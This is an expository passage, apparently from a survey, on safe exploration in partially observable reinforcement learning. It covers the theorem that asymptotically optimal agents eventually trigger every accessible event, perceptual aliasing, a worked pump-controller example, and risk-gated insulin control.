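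Partial access does help in some environments, and Shi and colleagues proved polynomial bounds for two kinds. In the first, each component changes independently of the others, as the conditions of separate radio channels might. In the second, the agent also gets noisy readings of the components it did not check, and these readings are informative enough to satisfy a version of the weakly revealing condition. The lamps meet neither requirement, because their colours are linked and the agent gets no reading from the one it isn't looking at.

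An agent that can measure everything hidden no longer needs exponentially many episodes to learn. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) considers environments where part of the state is always visible and the agent can choose to measure the rest. If the reward depends only on the visible part, two steps of observation always suffice to identify the state, with α = 1, and the agent can learn from a polynomial number of episodes. In the lock, an agent that could check the state after each action would again need 28 episodes. But as the title indicates, the measurements have delayed harmful effects of their own, so the agent also has to learn when a measurement is worth making.

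An agent can also see everything and still be unable to use it. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a combination lock in which each state produces observations from its own enormous set, much as a camera takes a slightly different picture every time. No two states share an observation, so someone who knew which observations went with which state could identify the state from a single one. The agent doesn't know this matching and almost never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot tell when it has made a mistake, and the number of episodes it needs becomes exponential again.

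Prior knowledge can solve this problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that an agent can learn from a polynomial number of episodes, however many different observations there are, if actions have predictable results and the agent starts with a set of candidate formulas for predicting future reward from the current observation, one of which is correct. For a real robot, that knowledge might come from a vision system already trained to recognise the situations that matter. If the vision system was never trained to recognise a blocked pipe, a camera pointed at the pipe may not help the robot detect the blockage.

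### State information during training

The agent may not need to see the state while it is acting if it can learn it afterwards. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) analyses training in which the agent acts on its ordinary observations and receives a record of all the hidden states at the end of each episode. In the lock, the record would show the step at which the environment first turned bad. The agent could cross off the action it took there, so it would again need at most 28 episodes. The general bound, as restated in *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023), is a regret of poly(H) · √((SO + SA)T) over T episodes, where S, O and A are the numbers of states, observations and actions. It does not include α, because the agent no longer has to infer the states from its observations.

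Engineers often use state information in training, usually from a simulator. In a common method called expert distillation, they first train an expert policy that can see the state, then train a second policy, which sees only the observations, to imitate it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that this method needs only polynomial numbers of samples and computing steps under what it calls the deterministic filter condition. Roughly, this means that the previous state, the latest action and the latest observation together determine the present state.

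The pump example shows what can go wrong without that condition. Suppose an expert controller can see the pipe, and its reward includes a penalty for floods. It runs the pump when the pipe is clear, waits when it is blocked, and never requests an inspection because it doesn't need one. A second controller, which sees only the gauge, learns to copy these actions. The gauge reads the same whether the pipe is clear or blocked, so the closest the second controller can come to copying the expert is to run the pump on 80% of occasions regardless of the pipe's state. This floods the storeroom on 16% of all occasions. A controller that inspected every time and ran the pump only after a "clear" result would cause a flood on 3% of occasions. The second controller can't learn to do this from the expert, because the expert never inspects the pipe.

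The same 2024 paper gives another method for a broader class of environments in which distillation fails. This method still uses the true states in training, but weights them by the agent's belief. It needs polynomially many samples and somewhat more than polynomial computing time. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the theory of training with extra state information is largely unexplored apart from a few results like these.

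The hindsight guarantee also depends on a complete record. Shi and colleagues point out that if the record leaves out part of the state, the exponential worst case returns. For the pump, somebody would have to check both the pipe and the storeroom after every episode, even when nothing seemed to go wrong.

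## Why an agent guaranteed to find the best behaviour never stops taking risks

Even the exponential bounds on exploration are finite, so after enough episodes the agent has a policy close to the best one and can stop experimenting. But those bounds assume that the environment has a limited number of states and restarts after every episode. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter dropped both assumptions in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that, under one further condition, an agent guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in any environment will eventually cause every event it keeps having a chance to cause, including its own destruction.

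### What the guarantee requires

The agent acts forever, receives rewards between 0 and 1, and knows the environment only through its history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment can be anything computable, meaning that a computer program could calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from that history. It may contain traps, change its rules over time, or never return to an earlier state. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes this class of environments as equivalent to POMDPs with infinitely many states, so it includes environments with hidden state.

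The value of a policy after a given history is its expected discounted future reward, rescaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Write V for the value of the agent's own policy and V* for the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for an agent that does not know its environment:

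- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V tends to 0 in every environment in the class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far tends to 0 in every environment in the class.

They considered only environments without randomness. In random ones, the gap or its average has to tend to 0 with probability 1.

Suppose one slot machine pays out two thirds of the time and another one third. An agent that learns this but still plays the worse machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is weakly optimal, because those steps make up a share of its time that shrinks towards zero. It isn't strongly optimal, because its expected reward falls short of the best possible at every one of those steps.

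Both standards ignore past mistakes because they compare the agent with the best policy from where it is now. An agent that has walked into a trap only has to do as well as possible there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent stuck in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. An agent can also meet both standards when choosing between the two doors that look the same, where every algorithm fails if the measure is total lost reward, because it is optimal one step after choosing either door.

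The extra condition, called the No Heaven assumption, is that the value never approaches 1 in the true environment, so the agent cannot reach a position where it gets nearly the maximum reward forever. The assumption still allows a reward of 1 on every second step, which has a value of about one half. Without it, an agent that recognised it was in such a position would have nothing better to look for and could safely stop exploring.

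### Why the agent has to try everything

The central step of the proof is the "try everything" lemma, which applies to any plan a program could follow and any situation a program could recognise from the history. If the situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent follows the plan from there infinitely many times, for any given number of steps.

The simplest plan has one step, such as pressing an unmarked button on a control panel. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to press the button but presses it only nine times, with nothing good coming of it. The proof derives a contradiction as follows:

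1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth press and then pays a reward of 1 at every step for ever.
2. This environment is computable, because its program is just the program for the true environment with a counter and a switch added. The agent's guarantee therefore has to hold there too.
3. Since the agent never presses the button a tenth time, it would see exactly the same things in both environments. No evidence it ever gets can rule out the second one.
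4. In the second environment, pressing the button has a value of 1 at every opportunity. The agent doesn't press it, so it gets only what it would get in the true environment, where the No Heaven assumption keeps the value below 1.
5. The gap between V* and V therefore never closes in the second environment, so the agent is not strongly optimal after all.

The same argument works for any other number of presses, so the agent can never stop for good.

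Longer plans need a further argument, because distant rewards count for little. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless maximum reward starting 1,000 steps from now has a value of only about 0.00004, which would not justify starting the plan. The proof therefore works through the plan one step at a time. The one-step argument shows that the agent takes the first step infinitely often. Each time it does, the second step might lead immediately to heaven, so the same argument shows that the agent also takes the second step infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to each remaining step.

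An environment in which the tenth press leads to hell is just as computable and fits the evidence just as well. But that possibility gives the agent no reason to leave the button alone. An agent in hell still meets the guarantee, even if it could have avoided hell, because nothing it does there can improve its results. It would fail the guarantee by missing heaven. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) similarly concludes that agents of this kind have no incentive to avoid traps, and even have to explore all of them "because they might contain hidden treasure".

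The agent can never settle what the button does, because the second environment has a counter that the agent cannot see. If the agent saw the whole state, there were finitely many states and actions had fixed results, pressing the button once in each state would be enough to find out. One of those presses might still be fatal, but the agent would have no reason to repeat any of them. With a hidden counter, the tenth press can have a different result from the first nine even though everything looks the same to the agent.

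*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with a similar structure. The agent can stay where it is for a small reward or take a long path with no reward along the way. From some unknown time onwards, there may be a large reward at the end of the path. The agent can find out only by going to the end, and it has to keep going back because the reward might have appeared since its last visit. An agent that could see from the start of the path whether the reward was there could wait until it appeared.

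### Destroyed or incapacitated

An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a particular plan for a fixed number of steps always has at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely many times. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which tends to 0. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

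The formula for accidents over many episodes applies here too, but if the event stays accessible, a strongly optimal agent cannot limit its total risk by dividing a fixed amount among the steps. It can make its attempts rarer over time, but it can never stop making them. For example, an agent that experiments at step t with probability 1/t does so on average about 14 times in the first million steps and 21 times in the first billion, and the total grows without limit.

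The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it applies only if the dangerous situation recurs on a positive share of all steps in the long run. It does not cover a danger that arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because an agent can ignore all of those steps and still have an average gap that tends to 0.

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". If that event becomes inaccessible instead of happening, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the agent incapacitated. They reason that for an advanced agent in the real world to lose every means of destroying itself, it would have to lose a great deal else too, much as a mental hospital that wants to remove every means of self-harm has to take away even pens. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, but one option they offer is to count all the histories that a particular person,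 reading the record, would describe as the agent's destruction.

But the proof also holds if the event is a fire, a broken vase or an injury to a bystander, rather than the agent's own destruction. In one way these are worse, because an agent that survives keeps experimenting and can do more damage.

Formally, an event is a set of histories, so damage counts as an event only if it leaves some trace in the agent's observations or rewards. A flood in a storeroom without a sensor leaves none. The last step of the proof still works for such damage if every attempt has at least probability ε of causing it, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The pump controller's pipe is blocked 20% of the time, so if the controller runs the pump ten times without inspecting, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, whether or not a sensor detects it.

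### Three agents that keep exploring

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent with a deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. Such an agent eventually has to stop exploring, and the environment might change afterwards without the agent noticing. An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this problem by exploring less and less often but never stopping.

Isolated random actions are not enough, however. If an agent experiments at step t with probability 1/t, independently each time, the expected number of times it experiments on two consecutive steps over its infinite life is exactly 1. It would eventually stop completing even two-step experiments. The three best-known agents for general environments therefore explore for many steps at a time. All three start with a prior probability for every computable environment and update it by Bayes' rule.

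The first uses Thompson sampling, another name for posterior sampling. There are no episodes here, so the agent keeps each environment it draws for one "effective horizon" before drawing again. This period is long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, 459 steps contain 99% of it. If the drawn environment is better than the real one, the agent learns this by pursuing rewards that do not exist, which is also how it gets into traps. Leike and colleagues proved that its expected gap tends to 0 and that it is not strongly optimal. They left open whether it is weakly optimal, although Cohen, Catt and Hutter treat it as such.

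BayesExp normally maximises expected reward. But whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring, it follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon. During that time, it ignores reward when choosing actions, so even a penalty for damage would not restrain it. The threshold falls towards 0 over time. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows slowly enough.

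*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the third agent, Inq, short for "inquisitive". It was the first agent proved to be strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step, the probability that it follows a given expedition is proportional to how much it expects to learn from it, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)) for an expedition of m steps. Because Inq has only a finite amount to learn, its total probability of exploring tends to 0.

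In 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* tested all three in a simulated grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The three agents explored until they fell into traps. Another agent, Mentee, avoided this by leaving its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were. The agents were simplified versions that planned only six steps ahead, so the experiment illustrates the problem more than it tests the theorem, which concerns an infinite run.

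### The agent that stops

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, also starts with a prior over all computable environments, but it has no separate rule for exploring. It experiments only if it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by experimenting, and it may eventually stop.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter show why with a simplified agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to action 1 always giving 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible value of i, starting from i = 0.

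At step 0, there is a 25% chance that action 1 already pays. If the agent tries it once, and keeps to it only if it pays, the expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

This is better than the 0.5 it would get by always taking action 0, so it should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100, and the chance that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Even if it were certain to start paying by the next trial, the expected value of that trial would be at most

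(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

That is less than 0.5, and the agent learns nothing about action 1 while taking action 0, so it never tries action 1 again.

If action 1 actually starts yielding reward at step 150, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of time. Laurent Orseau, who proved that Bayesian agents like AIXI are not asymptotically optimal, calls this the "good enough effect". Such an agent is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour, but in return it takes only a limited number of experimental risks.

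Giving up the guarantee of finding the best behaviour is often sensible. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out on something enormous.

AIXI isn't cautious, however. The agent in the example stops exploring because a trial reduces its reward, and it would stop at the same point if the trials were harmless. If damage doesn't affect the reward, the agent has no reason to stop before the damage happens. Even after it stops exploring, it can still do damage through actions it takes for their reward, such as running the pump.

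The agent may also stop exploring far too early. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that with a sufficiently bad prior, AIXI may never explore at all as long as its current policy yields some reward. When predicting random-looking bits, for example, it could keep getting only a third of them right, while guessing by coin toss would get half right.

Researchers who care mainly about performance therefore tend to see it as a defect when an agent stops exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling to AIXI. This may fix the failure to learn, but it also means the agent never stops taking risks.

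### What the theorem implies for real agents

The theorem sets no time limit, and the wait may be extremely long. To complete a given six-step expedition, Inq must choose to follow it at each of the six steps, with a probability of at most 1/252 each time. Unless it picks the same actions for some other reason, it completes the expedition at most about once in 256 trillion attempts. A danger one step away is a much more immediate concern than one that takes six deliberate steps to reach, which the machine might well never encounter before it stops working.

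The result also depends on the agent ruling out no computable environment in advance. Step 2 of the proof fails if the designers tell the agent that the button cannot lead to endless reward. A little prior knowledge could therefore make many dangerous experiments unnecessary, as with the book about tigers. But the designers have to be right, because an agent that has ruled out the true environment may never discover the mistake.

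It can also be good for an event to become inaccessible. If an engineer fits a valve that shuts off the pump whenever the pipe is blocked, floods become inaccessible and nobody loses anything. In the paper's example, a chess program with no way to destroy itself is hardly incapacitated. Other events matter less because the agent can recover from them. Leike and colleagues proved that if mistakes become ever easier to recover from, the regret of an agent using Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step tends to 0.

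Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic program can be even weakly optimal, because one can always construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program would choose. They thought a program with access to random numbers was unlikely to be weakly optimal either, but didn't rule it out. They also suggested that even weak optimality may be too much to ask, and that people usually care more about how an agent behaves soon than in the limit.

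An agent that falls short of the guarantee can still be unsafe. An ε-greedy agent with a fixed exploration rate also keeps trying every plan by chance. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, is a recent theoretical example. It predicts its future reward directly, without a model of the environment, and takes random actions at a fixed rate forever. If the set of predictors it considers includes the correct one, its gap eventually stays within any tolerance its designer chooses. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their proof requires a random action on at most one step in 10,000. At that maximum rate, an agent with four actions would still randomly take each one about once every 40,000 steps, even one it had already learned was disastrous.

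## Why a dangerous situation can look like a safe one

An agent that has learned that an action is disastrous in certain situations can avoid the harm only if it recognises those situations. Perceptual aliasing, in which different states look the same to the agent, becomes dangerous when an action is safe in one of those states and harmful in another. For example, running a pump is safe when the pipe is clear and harmful when it is blocked, but the agent can't tell which is the case from a gauge that doesn't show blockages.

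An agent without memory has to treat two such states alike. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore give the example of an agent going from an office to a printer. It may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions. If the agent always does the same thing in a hall, it can get stuck there forever, so its average journey is infinitely long. The best memoryless rule is to choose at random, going east with probability 2 − √2 (about 0.59) and west otherwise, which always gets the agent out eventually.

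Randomness helps here because a wrong turn only wastes time. If one of the halls had an open lift shaft to the east, the same rule would send the agent into it on most visits. The pump controller has a similar problem. Each run earns 10 but costs the owner 100 one time in five, an average loss of 10 per run. If the controller sees only the gauge, any rule that sometimes runs the pump is therefore worse than never running it.

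### What an agent learns from mixed experience

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent moves this estimate part of the way towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the agent sees the state, keeps trying every action in every state, and makes its adjustments smaller at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the correct values.

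An agent that doesn't see the state can run the same algorithm on its observations, but each estimate then mixes experience from all the states that look alike, in proportions that depend on where the agent has been.

Suppose a delivery robot cannot tell two corridors apart. Driving fast is worth 10 in the first corridor and −90 in the second, which ends in a staircase. If 5% of the robot's fast drives have been in the second corridor, it estimates that driving fast is worth about 5, so the action looks safe, although this estimate is wrong for both corridors. If the share is 20%, the estimate is −10, which is also wrong for both.

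The estimate can also change how often the robot meets the staircase. With an estimate of 5, the robot might switch to a faster route that passes the staircase more often. After some falls, the estimate drops below zero and the robot returns to its old route. It rarely meets the staircase there, so its occasional experiments with driving fast push the estimate up again. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note that Q-learning works well with small departures from full observability, but "cannot be guaranteed to converge" and oscillates even in some simple environments.

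Researchers have since proved convergence under extra conditions. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) considers an agent that explores with a fixed policy. The policy has to keep the agent and its environment circulating through all their joint states, which rules out traps, and the agent has to try every action infinitely often with every possible content of its memory. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) proves that a common variant of Q-learning, which uses regularisation to encourage exploration, also converges, but its final estimates depend on the policy the agent used to explore. Two robots exploring the same building with different policies could therefore settle on different values for driving fast, and one of them might treat the staircase corridor as safe. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021)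 cautions that even where such estimates converge, it isn't obvious that the result means anything.

The usual remedy is to give the agent memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) added a learned predictive model to track what the agent cannot currently see. A robot that remembers which door it came through may be able to tell the two corridors apart.

### The pump controller's best plan

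With a correct model, the controller can do better still by keeping a belief. Suppose it knows all the probabilities, and its designers have added the owner's loss to its reward. If b is its belief that the pipe is blocked, running the pump is worth

10(1 − b) − 90b = 10 − 100b

The value of running is positive only if b is below 10%. Before any inspection, b is 20%, so running is worth −10 and the controller should not do it.

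An inspection is right 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief after one "clear" reading is

(0.2 × 0.15) / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.85) = 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 4.2%

| Readings so far | Belief that the pipe is blocked | Value of running now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −10 |
| One "clear" | 4.2% | 5.8 |
| Two "clear" | 0.8% | 9.2 |
| One "blocked" | 58.6% | −48.6 |

The controller gets a "clear" reading 71% of the time. If it inspects once and runs the pump only after a "clear" reading, its average result is −1 + 0.71 × 5.8, or about 3.1.

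A second inspection is also worthwhile. The best plan is to keep inspecting until there are two more "clear" readings than "blocked" ones, or the reverse, then run the pump if "clear" is ahead and wait if "blocked" is. This takes 2.7 inspections on average and is worth 4.5. It causes a flood 0.6% of the time, compared with 3% for a single inspection. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same rule for the tiger problem, where the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. The rule requires memory, because the latest reading alone doesn't show which kind is ahead. It also assumes that the inspections make independent errors. If the same deposit in the pipe caused the same error in every inspection, a second "clear" would add no information and the risk of a flood would still be 4.2%.

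The best plan depends on how accurate the test is. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the agent had to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before opening a door. If the pipe test were 65% accurate, the controller would still put the chance of danger at 11.9% after one "clear" reading, which is too high to run the pump. No plan of repeated inspections would be worthwhile, so the controller would do best to leave the pump off.

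### Without the probabilities

A controller that is still learning has none of these figures, and plausible errors in estimating them lead to floods. Suppose its initial estimate is that pipes are blocked 1% of the time. By that estimate, an inspection would save at most 1 on average, no more than it costs, so the controller would run the pump without inspecting and flood the storeroom on one occasion in five. If it estimated the cost of a flood at 5 instead of 100, it would run the pump even when it put the probability of a blockage at 100%.

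The controller could try to learn how far to trust the inspection by comparing readings with results. To show with 95% confidence that the risk after a "clear" reading is below 10%, it would need 29 such runs in a row without a flood. The true risk is 4.2%, so the controller has only a 29% chance of completing all 29 without a flood, and 29 runs cause 1.2 floods on average. Testing the "blocked" reading would cause far more floods, about six in ten runs. The controller could not learn from any of these floods without a sensor in the storeroom.

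*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that, in general, an agent with no safeguard to block unsafe actions has to take an action to learn that it may lead somewhere unsafe. A belief can protect an agent that already has a correct model, but not one that is still building its model from accidents. The owner could avoid most of these accidents by giving the controller the test's error rate and the cost of a flood at the start. Some methods of blocking actions need less information, because they use only the belief support.

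### When looking does damage

The inspection in this example costs 1 and leaves the pipe unchanged, but many other ways of gathering information can do damage. A robot can learn whether ice will bear its weight by stepping onto it, and a software agent can learn what a script does by running it.

Suppose the only way to inspect the pipe is to run the pump for a few seconds, which spills water if the pipe is blocked, for a loss of 20. The expected loss from each test is now 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. Testing once and running the pump if the result is "clear" was worth 4.1 before subtracting the loss from inspecting, so it is now worth −0.9, and the controller should neither test nor run the pump. The break-even point is a spill loss of 15.5. A controller that knew the size of the spill loss could work this out in advance, but one that didn't would have to run the test to learn that it was harmful.

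An agent may also inspect too rarely. The controller's original reward leaves out the owner's loss, so an inspection only lowers the reward by 1. A controller that learned from that reward would stop inspecting, because doing so would increase its reward.

### Not knowing which environment it is in

So far the hidden state has been something physical that a better sensor could reveal. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can face hidden state even when its sensors show everything. An agent trained in a limited number of situations usually has several explanations of how the world works that all fit its training but differ elsewhere. In a new place, it doesn't know which one is true.

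Ghosh and colleagues model this as an "epistemic POMDP", named for the agent's lack of knowledge. Each state is a pair (M, s), where M is a complete environment and s is the ordinary state within it. At the start of each episode, M is drawn at random, according to how probable each environment is given the training data, and it stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees s exactly but never sees M. They proved that a policy's expected performance in new situations equals its performance in this POMDP if the agent's initial probabilities for the environments are right.

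The paper's main example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so ordinary training teaches it to ignore the windows. In a new zoo, the map still shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would find the otters more often by looking through the windows.

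An agent that had to name the item of clothing in a picture showed a related failure. Each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, and the agent could then guess again. The agent, a neural-network version of Q-learning, gave one answer per picture and repeated it forever if it was wrong. An agent that worked through the possible answers by elimination did just as well in training and better on new pictures. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a separate essay on this work, describes the same behaviour in mazes, where an agent that walks into a wall by mistake keeps walking into it.

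Process of elimination is a good strategy only if the agent survives its first wrong guess, so it would not help with the two doors to heaven and hell. That problem also fits the epistemic POMDP, with the arrangement of the doors as the hidden M.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a policy that is best in most of the possible environments can do arbitrarily badly on average over all of them, and that the policy that does best on average may take actions that are not the best in any single environment. Inspecting the pipe is such an action, because a controller that knew the pipe's condition would never inspect it.

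Calculating with every possible environment is rarely feasible, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP. It trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training situations and penalises each one for differing from their combined policy. In 2021 they tested it with four policies on four video games, using 200 training levels per game. On new levels, LEEP scored higher than the standard algorithm PPO in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its initial random policy.

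These experiments measured reward, not damage. LEEP's combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four policies favours, which seems wrong for dangerous settings. This worked better than averaging the policies, presumably because an extra attempt in a game does little harm. Where a mistake can be permanent, it would make more sense to drop an action if any one of the policies predicted harm.

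### Estimating danger from recent history

Since a learning agent rarely has the model it needs to compute a correct belief, many practical methods have it act on a window of recent observations and actions. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a longer window helps. The simulated agent crosses a grid of 49 squares to a goal. It receives only one of five observations, such as "safe" or "near-hazard", and many squares give the same one. Some observations are also wrong. Each step on an unsafe square has a cost of 1, and the agent is supposed to keep its expected discounted cost below 0.692. Zaccaria and colleagues also trained agents that ignored this limit.

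| Steps of history | Reward, with limit | Cost above limit | Reward, limit ignored | Cost above limit, limit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.54 | 1.89 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.33 | 2.90 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.30 | 2.96 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.24 | 3.53 | 0.92 |

With no history, the agent incurred about twice the permitted cost. Four steps of history doubled its reward and cut the excess cost by about two thirds. For the agents that ignored the limit, more history raised the reward fivefold but did not reliably reduce the cost, which was highest with three steps. Memory lets an agent distinguish more situations, but the agent uses this to avoid unsafe squares only if its training discourages entering them.

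An agent that cannot see its position is at a disadvantage even when it keeps a full belief over where it might be. A planner that knew the exact model and kept a belief over all 49 squares earned 3.43 within the limit, while an agent that could see its position earned 4.16. The planner tended to go around the edge of the grid when it was unsure, while the agent that could see took the central corridor.

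The algorithm keeps an entry for every possible history, so it needs much more memory as the window gets longer. With five observations and four actions, there are 800,000 possible histories of four steps. The theory also assumes that old observations lose their relevance at a steady rate, so it doesn't cover a warning sign that the agent passed once, long ago. The guarantee applies to the average over all the policies the agent uses during training, so individual policies can exceed the limit.

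Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, use recent history to answer a narrower question: how likely is each available action to cause a safety violation soon? The method works as follows:

1. It condenses the last few observations and actions into a short summary.
2. From this summary, a learned predictor gives each action a a risk ρ(a) between 0 and 1.
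3. Several separately trained estimators judge the future reward from each action. The method takes the highest estimate, Q⁺(a), and the lowest, Q⁻(a), and combines them as (1 − ρ(a)) · Q⁺(a) + ρ(a) · Q⁻(a).
4. It discards actions whose risk is above a threshold and chooses the one with the highest combined value from the rest. If every action is above the threshold, it takes the least risky one.

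The method is therefore optimistic about actions that look safe and pessimistic about ones that look dangerous. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it on a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, where the controller reads a glucose sensor and chooses an insulin dose every three minutes. It has no information about meals, and insulin takes effect only after a delay. The summary covered 24 minutes, and the risk threshold was 0.25. They trained the controller for a simulated month, then evaluated it for 14 days. Glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL is in range, and anything below 70 is too low.

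| Controller | Adults, in range | Adults, too low | Adolescents, in range | Adolescents, too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| PID (a standard feedback controller) | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| Planner with a belief | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |

Risk gating kept glucose in range the longest in both groups and needed about a tenth of the planner's computing time. But adults spent nearly twice as long with low glucose under risk gating as under PPO, and low glucose is the more immediate danger. Results also varied a good deal between patients, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points in adults' time in range.

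In two simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the method had safety costs of 37 and 106, compared with 110 and 278 for PPO, but it earned a little under half of PPO's reward. Some other algorithms had even lower safety costs but achieved much less of the task.

In the glucose task, the risk predictor agreed 98% of the time with a later calculation of whether the risk was above or below the threshold. The later calculation used the same risk formula, with the actual next glucose reading filled in. The agreement therefore shows that the predictor anticipates the next reading well, but not whether the formula captures the medical danger.

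People also have to choose the threshold and design much of the summary for each task. A threshold of 0.25 would be too high for the pump, because it would allow running without an inspection at a 20% risk, when running is worthwhile only below 10%. The right threshold depends on the cost of the damage, which a probability of harm does not include. Liu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single risk score cannot in general hold all the information in a belief.

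The predictor also has to learn from violations the agent can observe, so it is least reliable at the start of training. In the glucose experiments, Liu, Chen and colleagues had a rule-based teacher choose the doses during a warm-up period, partly to reduce unsafe exploration. They also added fixed rules that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, so the controller did not have to learn those dangers by trial and error.

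## Why the agent may not notice what it has broken

An insulin controller that gives too large a dose can learn from its mistake because later sensor readings show low glucose. Many other kinds of damage give the agent nothing to learn from. It may have no sensor for the damage, it may sense the damage but have no reason to count it as harm, or the signs may come too late for it to connect them with its actions.

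### Three ways to miss damage

In 2016, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Its sensor readings presumably did not distinguish the faeces from ordinary dirt, and a better sensor might have prevented the incident. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it among several incidents in their survey of side effects.

A robot may see the scratch it made on a wall without recognising it as unwanted. A better sensor would not help, because the robot needs to know what people want, which a camera cannot detect.

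Delay causes a different problem. An agent that sees the whole state sees the full effect of an action at the next step. Zhang and Liu point out in *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that when state is hidden, the agent cannot clearly separate the effects of one action from those of later actions. To judge an action properly, the agent has to consider it together with every way it might behave over many later steps, and the number of these grows exponentially. If water from the pump took a week to soak through to a room with a sensor, the controller would have run the pump many more times by then, mostly without harm.

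Even an agent that traced every loss to its cause could give too little weight to a loss that arrives late. Suppose the pump controller eventually received each loss of 100 as part of its reward and attributed it to the right run. A run earns 10 and causes an average loss of 20, so the controller should stop running the pump. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a loss that arrives 69 steps later counts for slightly less than half. The average loss then counts for just under 10, and running the pump looks profitable.

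Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. The flooded storeroom fits their scheme as follows.

| Property | Possible values | Flooded storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Costly, but nobody gets hurt |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | The owner can reverse it, the controller cannot |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable by waiting, mostly avoidable by inspecting |
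| Frequency | Common or rare | One uninspected run in five |
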